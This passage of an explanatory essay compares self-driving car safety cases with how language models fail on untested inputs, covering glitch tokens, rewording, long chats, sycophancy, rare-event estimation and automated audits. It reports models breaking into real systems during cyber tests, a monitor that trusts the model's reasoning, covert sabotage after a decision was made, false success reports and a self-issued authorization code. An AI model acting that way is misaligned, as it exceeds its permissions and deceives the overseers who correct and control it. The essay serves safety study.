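All of these methods leave gaps, and a safety case should list them. The main standard for writing one is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published on April 1, 2020. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard concerns the quality of a company's argument that its vehicle is safe. The 281-page document contains no driving test, and UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk.

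Engineers can plan for unknown situations by writing down the assumptions in a safety case and checking them against measurements from the road. UL 4600 calls these measurements "safety performance indicators". *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives as examples the number of collisions and the number of pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect. The second is more useful for prevention because another sensor may still detect the pedestrian, so engineers can learn of the problem before anyone is hurt. Edge Case Research (2020), a safety company where Koopman was chief technology officer, adds that the indicators should show whether data from the road matches what the developer expected.

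Uber's car might have had an entry like this one, which is an illustration and not a document that Uber wrote:

| Part of the argument | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car avoids pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk |
| Assumption | The software labels a pedestrian correctly and keeps that label |
| Evidence | Crossings on a closed course and in simulation |
| Indicator | Share of pedestrians on recorded drives whose label changes |
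| Known gap | The software assumes that moving objects labeled "other" will stay still |
| Protection if the claim is false | Automatic emergency braking and two operators |
| Still unknown | How the software labels people carrying or pushing large objects |

The assumption is the most useful line. Uber's software relied on it to predict midblock crossings, so anyone writing the argument honestly would have had to include it. Uber already reviewed recordings from its cars, and operators occasionally encountered jaywalkers, so checking how consistently the software had labeled those people might have exposed the fault without a collision. The last two lines would also have made it harder for Uber to switch off Volvo's braking and remove the second operator without reconsidering the claim.

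This best case for UL 4600 assumes a company that wants to find its own mistakes. The standard came out two years after the crash and does not set benchmarks for road tests of prototypes. A careless developer could write a long safety case with convenient assumptions and indicators that never raise an alarm. It is also hard to measure whether safety cases reduce crashes, because the companies that take them seriously probably differ from the others in many ways.

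*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists unforeseen edge cases, software updates and changes in the world among the things that can invalidate a safety case after release. A developer cannot write an indicator for a danger that nobody has imagined, but it can count how often its cars meet a situation that the safety case does not cover. If that number stays high after millions of miles, the safety case is missing something important, even if no one has been hurt yet.

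## How language models fail on inputs nobody tested

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge collection of text to predict what text is likely to come next. Further training turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions, holds long conversations and operates other software.

Uber could keep its cars on mapped roads and below 45 mph, but a general-purpose assistant has to accept whatever people type. Its developers can test only a tiny share of that before release. Some of what they miss is strange, such as a string of letters that hardly ever occurred in training. Much of it is ordinary: a familiar question in new words, a conversation longer than any test, or a false description of the setting. (People also write inputs deliberately to make models misbehave, which is a security problem with an adversary searching for the gaps.)

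### Tokens that hardly occur in training

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The model learns how to treat each number from the training texts in which it appears. Developers fix the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before they train the model, and they often build it from different text than they use for training. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but nearly absent from the model's gets its own token, and the model learns almost nothing about it.

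While studying the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models, Rumbelow and Watkins accidentally found tokens that the models failed to repeat (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute", and for "TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". An older model replied to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk."

Rumbelow and Watkins then ran the same kind of test on all 50,257 tokens and narrowed the failures to 374. About 240 of these were harmless fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The others made the models stall, insult the user or produce unrelated words. The researchers suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer had included Reddit threads, gaming logs and the internal pages of online shops, which OpenAI may have left out when it trained the models. OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by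 February 14, 2023.

Land and Bartolo provided better evidence for this explanation in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They picked out suspicious tokens from the model's internal numbers, then tested each one with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. If the model still gave the token a probability below 1 percent, they counted it as under-trained.

| Model | Source of its tokenizer | Under-trained tokens among those tested |
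|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | Trained on the same data as the model | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX learned from the text that its developers had used to build that tokenizer. OLMo has nearly 18 times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison is close to a natural experiment. GPT-2 and GPT-J show the same pattern less strongly. Because OLMo's training data is public, Land and Bartolo could check that the tokens they suspected were under-trained rarely appeared in it.

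Earlier researchers typically found that 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary was under-trained. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates of 12 to 20 percent in ten open models. It counts a token as faulty if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters, so the higher rates don't mean the problem has grown. Counting characters is hard for a program that processes tokens instead of letters, and for 15 to 29 percent of the faulty tokens, the model failed only that task.

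The failures can still matter in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", which is a single token. A model described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome".

Their repair replaces each faulty token with a series of better-learned tokens that spell the same string. It fixed 85 percent of the faulty tokens and reduced the average failure rate from about 15 percent to 2.3 percent. Deleting the rule that creates the faulty token is simpler, but it raised the overall failure rate in both models that the researchers tried. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for example, also prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". Waymo's school bus fault similarly began with a change that disrupted a rule elsewhere in the system. Replacing the tokens did not fully solve the problem in practical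 tasks such as copying text and completing code, where it raised average accuracy on faulty tokens from 45 to 68 percent.

The label "other" in the Uber car was most like an under-trained token, because it gave no information about where Herzberg might go. However, Uber's engineers had decided that objects with this label would stay still, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose to make "SolidGoldMagikarp" produce "distribute".

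A language model's vocabulary is a finite list, so developers can test every token in it, which they can't do for everything that might cross a road. This makes under-trained tokens unusually easy to find. But testing tokens one at a time doesn't cover their combinations. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 16 billion ordered pairs, and most questions are much longer than two tokens.

### Familiar questions in different words

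A model calculates its answer from the exact tokens it receives, so two questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently are different inputs. Training usually makes their answers match, but doesn't guarantee it.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by 5 percentage points or less. But on up to 23 percent of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings.

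An average can hide this because gains and losses cancel out. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3 percent with the original wording and 52.7 percent when the researchers took its most common result across the wordings. That looks perfectly stable, yet the grade had changed on 16 percent of the questions. (Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.)

Random variation is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the researchers set the models to choose their most probable output every time. Changes in meaning may explain some of it, since people who checked about 1,250 of the reworded questions agreed that 92 to 98 percent meant the same as the originals. Stricter checks did not change the conclusions.

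The newest models in that study were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, which are now well behind the best models. More recent evidence is mixed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge from images how well a robot is carrying out an instruction. Larger models tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-5.1 but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

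By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable overall shift in four models across 262 reworded prompts asking whether to deal first with a living being or an object. But many individual answers can change without moving the total, as the GPT-3.5 figures show. Wording now seems to be a modest problem for a model's average score, though it may be a larger one for somebody who asks a question once.

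Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can lower a model's performance more than rewording the prompt does. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks with and without unrelated material. A random document reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9 percent, and an unrelated chat history reduced it by almost 20 percent.

These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's lowest scores. An ordinary average of the same scores falls by about 7.5 and 16 percent. The drops also varied by task. With the unrelated chat history, the model's score fell from 88 to 83 on competition mathematics and from 75 to 40 on retail customer service tasks. Giving models tools such as search and a calculator raised their scores on clean inputs but lowered them on cluttered ones.

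Irrelevant details in a question also cause errors. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models scored 14 to 20 percentage points lower on Bangla mathematics problems that included unnecessary facts. Those models were fairly small, so the drop may differ for the best current ones.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a 2026 failure on a very ordinary input. When a user typed "see the below" and a dash, with nothing after it, Claude Opus 5 could write the missing text as though it were the user. The results included made-up conversations about mental illness. Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), a personal blog, describes a test of whether the text leaked from the hidden formatting around a chat. The test prompt was the first lines of a web page's settings, ending in the word "post", and the model continued that word as "post_id" and "post_title". Hidden formatting could not have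 been written to fit the user's last word, so the model was apparently continuing the user's text, which is what language models learn to do before they learn to be assistants.

Tang and colleagues cite this case as an example of a faulty token, but every word in the prompt is common. The prompt was unusual only because it stopped where people normally paste something. One commenter reproduced the effect about 70 percent of the time, while others couldn't reproduce it or reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had patched it.

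The unstable answers resemble the Uber software's unstable labels for Herzberg. The car, however, received all its readings of her within a few seconds, so the software could have compared the labels and detected the disagreement. A chatbot usually gets one version of a question, so nothing in the conversation shows that another wording would have changed the answer. Faghih and colleagues improved accuracy somewhat by having models reword each question and answer all the versions, but each answer then takes more computation.

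### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A test with only one question and one answer can't detect this failure.

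Some late failures would happen even if the safeguards never weakened, because a longer conversation has more replies that could fail. If each reply had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a safety rule, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18 percent chance of at least one violation. To show that safeguards weaken, developers need to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in conversations. OpenAI's post did not include that comparison.

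Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) has better evidence, though from a different kind of task. Claude Mythos 5, working alone on a long exercise, started acting on systems it had no permission to touch. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with an added message telling the model to keep to the systems named in its task.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
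|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90 percent |
| One turn earlier | 55 percent |
| Two turns earlier | 45 percent |
| Three turns earlier | 40 percent |
| No reminder | 0 percent |

The instruction was the same each time, but a few turns of the model's own activity overrode it more than half the time. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The same mechanism seems plausible in long chats, since the model predicts each reply from everything before it, and recent messages increasingly outnumber the original instructions. But a chat with a distressed person differs greatly from a technical exercise, and one model's behavior doesn't establish the cause of another's.

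Anthropic now plans tests that run for thousands of turns. These should help, but they are slow and expensive, and the number of ways a conversation can develop grows with every message.

In Tempe, the operator was the part of the system that deteriorated over time. Watching Vasquez only at the start of her training would have revealed little about her attention on her 74th trip around the loop. But a language model doesn't become complacent, bored or tired. Its behavior changes because the text it is working from has changed, and starting a new conversation removes that text unless the product carries information over from earlier chats.

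### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them excessively. It also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained what had happened. Among other changes, it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, so this rewarded flattery and weakened another part of the training that had limited it.

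The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery.

The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because people tend to give better ratings to a model that flatters them, at least for a while, so the fault looked like a success in the results. The testers' unease was vaguer than a score, but it was the only evidence of a problem. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and would let concerns about behavior block a release even when the numbers looked good. The new tests should catch another flattering update. Letting concerns block a release matters more for faults that nobody has thought to measure, but it depends on managers being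 willing to delay a release because a few people are uneasy about it.

Uber had also relied on a measure that left out something important when it gave Vasquez an award without checking whether she watched the road. But OpenAI had a warning from people who had used the updated model, whereas apparently nobody at Uber had looked at the video of Vasquez. OpenAI could also restore the previous version for everyone within days, although that didn't help any users who had already followed bad advice.

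### The tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions gave each model a fictional target and stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in the tests, which an outside company had built, gave the models access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to access.

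(The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had given the model internet access on purpose.)

Anthropic's first report, in July, described three of the incidents, which the company had found by searching 141,006 test runs. Anthropic thought then that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation, which would make the incidents mainly a failure of the test setup. In September, the company withdrew that explanation. It said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that the models' reasoning had been biased toward carrying on.

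The false statement about the internet affected the models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. The model later found evidence it couldn't explain away and stopped its attack. That may have been luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation.

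The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated while it uploaded harmful software to a public repository and used what it obtained there to enter a real company's database. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged the evidence that way about 1 percent of the time.

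At one point in the run, Anthropic added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model continued beyond the limits of the exercise about as often as before. It did stop continuing by the same route when told plainly that it had reached a live system on the public internet.

Anthropic did not find a single cause. Many of the exercises used to train its models are simulations, so the models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever the evidence is unclear. The company also thinks it was wrong to remove some exercises from Mythos 5's training that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It had worried that those exercises were making the model lazy.

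None of Anthropic's tests before release had covered this situation, a cybersecurity exercise with "mixed signals of simulation and realism" and no solution within the permitted systems. The combination could have been anticipated, since each feature is easy to imagine and test setups often contain mistakes. But picking it out beforehand from all the other combinations would have been much harder than naming it after the incidents.

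The newer models do better than Mythos 5, but the trend isn't steady. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. Three other models, two of them older than Mythos 5, did so in 12 to 22 percent.

These rates are hard to interpret because another program was trying to provoke bad behavior. The two newest models also took such actions only after correctly writing that the setting was simulated. Anthropic can't safely repeat the experiment on real companies, so it has to estimate how a model would act in the real world from tests that the model can correctly identify as simulations.

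The Uber software made a comparable mistake when it gave more weight to a bicycle's usual path than to Herzberg's observed movement. Both companies also tested without some safeguards. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking for its tests, and Anthropic ran these tests without the protections in its released products, which is normal when measuring what a model can do. Anthropic found that the protections on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

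One safeguard would probably have failed for the same reason the model did. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, it flagged about 50 percent.

In Tempe, a correct prediction would have led the Uber software to brake. Mythos 5, by contrast, sometimes wrote that its target might be real and carried on, so correcting its understanding of the situation would not have been enough unless the correction was impossible to dismiss.

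## How rare language-model failures are sought, and how far the comparison with cars holds

Suppose a language model fails once in every 100 million queries. A million tests would have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the failure, but a billion uses would produce about 10 failures. By the rule of three, a million tests without a failure are compatible with as many as 3,000 failures in a billion uses. People query language models billions of times a day, so a billion uses is a realistic number.

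Tests can also miss failures on the questions they include. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may answer a question safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

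The rise may be somewhat exaggerated because another language model judged which answers were harmful. If that judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, 63 percent of questions with 10,000 harmless answers each would appear to have at least one harmful answer.

### Extrapolating from the worst test prompts

Developers can't run a billion tests before each release, but they can measure the chance that a random answer to a test prompt shows an unwanted behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Two prompts may both get safe answers in a test, even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful answer and the other 1 in a million.

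The method uses extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. It converts each prompt's elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and takes the ten prompts with the highest scores. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the highest ones lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of prompts.

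In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. The factor in this invented example is two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | Chance of failure for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
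| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 prompts could still learn that a larger release would probably include a prompt on which the model fails fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

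Those are useful forecasts, but a 50-fold error could easily change a decision about whether to release a model. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because that takes little computation, but a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku had much lower errors.

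The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line to a million times as many, with nothing to confirm that it stays straight. Angell and colleagues later applied extreme-value statistics to 7,725 reworded harmful questions, using 30 percent of them to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the questions were 25 rewordings each of only 309 originals, so most of the "unseen" questions probably closely resembled some of those used to make the predictions.

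### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Extrapolation still requires an elicitation probability for each of the worst test prompts, and some failures are too rare to measure by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a very simple version of this problem. It tests methods for estimating how often tiny language models, given random strings of tokens, rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have found nothing.

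They compared two approaches. Importance sampling, which engineers also use for driving simulations, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input, because it uses numbers that the model calculates internally. Suppose the token appears only when two of these numbers are both unusually high, and each is high for 1 input in 10,000. If they vary independently, both will be high for 1 input in 100 million, and researchers can calculate this without seeing it happen.

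Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it must fail. Some programs scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Treating the outputs as random still gives an easy estimate of how often that output occurs. If some language-model failures are this hard to find, a method that has to find one first will give a risk estimate of zero.

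Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and type of input. Even with that many inputs, a one-in-a-billion token occurs only about four times, so the "true" rates for the rarest tokens were themselves rough.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) confirmed in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The activation method tended to overestimate, apparently because the model's internal numbers aren't really independent. Their own method also works on these numbers, but it reaches the rare event through a series of easier steps, as subset simulation does for cars. It was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the activation method could do better because it erred on the high side. For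 a catastrophic failure, erring high seems better, provided the estimate isn't so high that developers ignore it.

Later methods estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal numbers to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered version, and use importance sampling to correct for the change. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. It also produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, but the researchers took 10,000 ordinary samples per question, too few to confirm risks that small.

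In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train an altered version of a model to produce the rare event, while limiting how far it moves from the original. A model that moves too far may produce one version of the failure repeatedly and miss the others. For simple events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as certain tokens appearing in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. On the smaller of the two models tested, 95 percent of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

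| Study | What varies | Rarity tested | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Input | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Tiny, with 1 to 4 layers |
| Jones and colleagues | Mainly input | Worst of up to 90,000 prompts | Claude 3 and 3.5 models |
| Angell and colleagues | Output | About 1 in 10,000 | Five models, such as Llama-3.1-8B |
| Yang and colleagues | Output | Down to 1 in a billion | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters |

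The methods that have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion did so for small models and simple events. Angell and colleagues measured realistic harms, but only at much higher rates, and in single answers from models that didn't reason step by step. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training or altering a model. It repeatedly shifts computing time toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure, and it improved estimates on modern large models as well as small ones. Nobody seems to have verified a one-in-a-billion estimate for a serious failure in a leading model, since the check would take billions of runs.

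### Automated searches for unwanted behavior

All these estimates require somebody to name the failure in advance. A broader approach is to put a model in many situations and check for any worrying behavior. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this with three language models. An "auditor" model works from a short description of a scenario, playing the user and simulating any tools. The model being tested responds over several turns, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behavior such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

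Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results for 181 scenarios. Each of two auditors ran every scenario once, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest results, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them.

If a model had no failures in its 362 transcripts, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 0.8 percent, or 8 million in a billion. That rate would apply only to Petri's scenarios, many of which are designed to elicit misbehavior. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare models, not to estimate how often they fail in use.

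Other researchers are trying to make the search more effective. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, from the research organization FAR.AI, describes investigator agents that learn to write prompts likely to bring out a described behavior. One agent found that the model Qwen could advise a distressed user to self-harm. The researchers also calculate a minimum rate for such rare behaviors. *AuditBench* (2026) tests investigator agents by planting a hidden behavior in a model and running an agent 16 times with each set of tools to see whether it can identify the behavior. This is a sensible check because finding nothing is reassuring only if such searches usually find the behaviors that exist. Planted behaviors may still be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident.

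### Why test results may not carry over

Jones and colleagues assume that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but they note that users may find new uses for a model and that people seeking harmful answers may change their approach as they learn what works. Even innocent differences in wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of responding harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobia. The highest estimate among 25 rewordings was 28 percent. This example is extreme, but it shows that the risk measured for one wording can be a very poor guide to the risk when the same question is worded differently.

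Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Some clues are hard to remove. For example, a test of whether a model will abuse its authority has to give it that authority. Other clues come from careless design, such as an obvious trap or a user who behaves implausibly. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many scenarios and added a program that returned unrealistic messages to the auditor for revision. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3 percent.

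That is an improvement, but more than half of the mentions remain. The figure also covers only suspicions that the model wrote down, and Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how the changes affected unexpressed ones. The changes also led several models to take fewer unrequested actions, probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become too subtle for the models to notice. A lower misbehavior score could therefore mean either that a model is safer or that it missed the opportunity to misbehave.

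In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test models that could edit files and run experiments in a simulated AI laboratory. In the scenario, the model had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced a data file with zeros, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run. The other ten models never did so across 200 runs, although most of these models sometimes interfered openly.

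In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test, which it did more often than any other model. It committed secret sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the 8 in which it expressed no suspicion. The difference is far too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior. The results can't be used to rank the models either, because the researchers had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

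A model's belief that it is being tested can bias the results. The model might behave better because it thinks it is being observed, or worse because it treats the consequences as imaginary, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it broke into a real company's system. The Uber car's software, by contrast, would have applied the same rules to a dummy on a closed course as to Herzberg, so a realistic enough test could have revealed what the car would do on the road.

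### Listing cases or training judgment

Developers can tell a model what to do in each situation they foresee, or train it to judge situations for itself. Anthropic describes the character and behavior it wants from Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a published document that guides Claude's training. *Claude's Constitution* explains why Anthropic mostly prefers judgment. Rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for people to manipulate a model. But people who write rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and rules can do harm when a model follows them where they don't serve their purpose.

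Askell and colleagues also worry that training a model on a narrow rule could make it behave worse elsewhere. Suppose developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this won't help the person. Claude might learn a general habit of protecting itself at the user's expense, and then behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

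Uber's prediction software shows the weakness of lists, because its list of possible goals for a pedestrian didn't include crossing midblock. A system with good general judgment wouldn't have needed that entry. But the constitution says that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, and says that rules make most sense when mistakes would be severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation.

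Judgment is harder to verify because a tester needs to know what good judgment would have produced. Anyone can check whether a model recommended professional help in a particular conversation, but two careful testers may disagree about whether it should have. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a personal blog post by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, adds that people can debate rules, settle on them, and record the changes. According to the post, models do need judgment in situations nobody foresaw, but they should use it to interpret people's rules instead of making up their own.

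This objection is strongest for actions that are dangerous and easy to define. But a language model may not follow a rule written for it. Uber's software applied its rule about unknown objects every time because the rule was part of the program. A rule in a training document only makes certain behavior more likely, so developers still have to test how often the model follows it.

Judgment can also be tested to some extent. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and uses Petri to create difficult conversations for each. The violation rate fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures depend on the scenarios the auditor invented, and Claude models helped write those scenarios and review the results.

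One of the remaining failures shows why judgment needs limits. Claude Opus 4.6, monitoring a simulated computer network at night, mistook a routine backup for an attack. After failing to reach anyone for about three minutes, it created its own authorization code and disconnected 2,400 clients. A rule requiring human approval for such a large shutdown would have been easy to state and test. But the rule could have done harm in a real attack, so somebody would still have to decide whether a needless shutdown or a delayed one would be worse.

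### Whether cars and language models fail alike

Missy Cummings, an engineer who served as senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that language models and self-driving cars have a lot in common. She says both make statistical guesses from their training data, one about the next word and the other about the next steering or braking command. Developers can't model every possibility, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict. Changing the order of words in a prompt can change a chatbot's answer, and a different sun angle may change how a car drives along the same road. Her main example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models.

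Cummings is right that language models and self-driving cars can both work well on familiar inputs and fail on slightly different ones. But statistical guessing explains only part of the Tempe crash. It fits the software's unstable labels for Herzberg, but the rules that discarded her tracking history and treated unknown objects as stationary were design decisions that engineers could have found by reading the specification. Cummings also wrote before the current generation of models, and her claim that such systems can't assess whether their own guesses are good enough now seems too sweeping.

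The transportation engineer Steven Shladover takes the opposing view in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*. He sees "fundamental differences" between putting words together and driving on public roads, because a driving mistake can kill passengers and anyone nearby. American drivers have a fatal crash about once in 3.6 million hours, or 411 years of continuous driving. To match that record, software must be far more dependable than a phone app, and he argues that it can't rely entirely on machine learning. He wants the software to include explicit safety rules and regulators to approve a safety case before release.

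Most of this is compatible with Cummings's argument, because she compares how the systems produce errors and he compares the harm they cause. She also agrees that cars are more dangerous. The comparison therefore works fairly well for finding faults but less well for deciding how much testing is enough. How well it works also depends on what the language model can do. Some language models, called agents, can take actions by themselves, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money.

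| | Driverless car | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Anything that happens on the roads where it operates | Almost anything people can type | The same, plus files, websites and messages it reads |
| Cost of a test | High on the road, low in simulation | Low for one answer, higher for long conversations | Higher, because it needs a realistic setting and many steps |
| Hostile users | Few | Many, who can try repeatedly | Many, plus outsiders who can plant text for it to read |
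| Time to react | Often a few seconds or less | Usually enough for a person to read the answer | Sometimes none before an action takes effect |
| Safe fallback | Usually a stop, which can be dangerous | Declining or asking a question, which can fail someone in a crisis | Pausing to ask, which may leave a task half done |
| Speed of repair | Days to months | Hours or days to restore an old version, longer to retrain | The same, but past actions may be permanent |
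| Severity of harm | Immediate injury or death | Often minor, but can include death through bad advice or misuse | Can include lost data, stolen money and break-ins |

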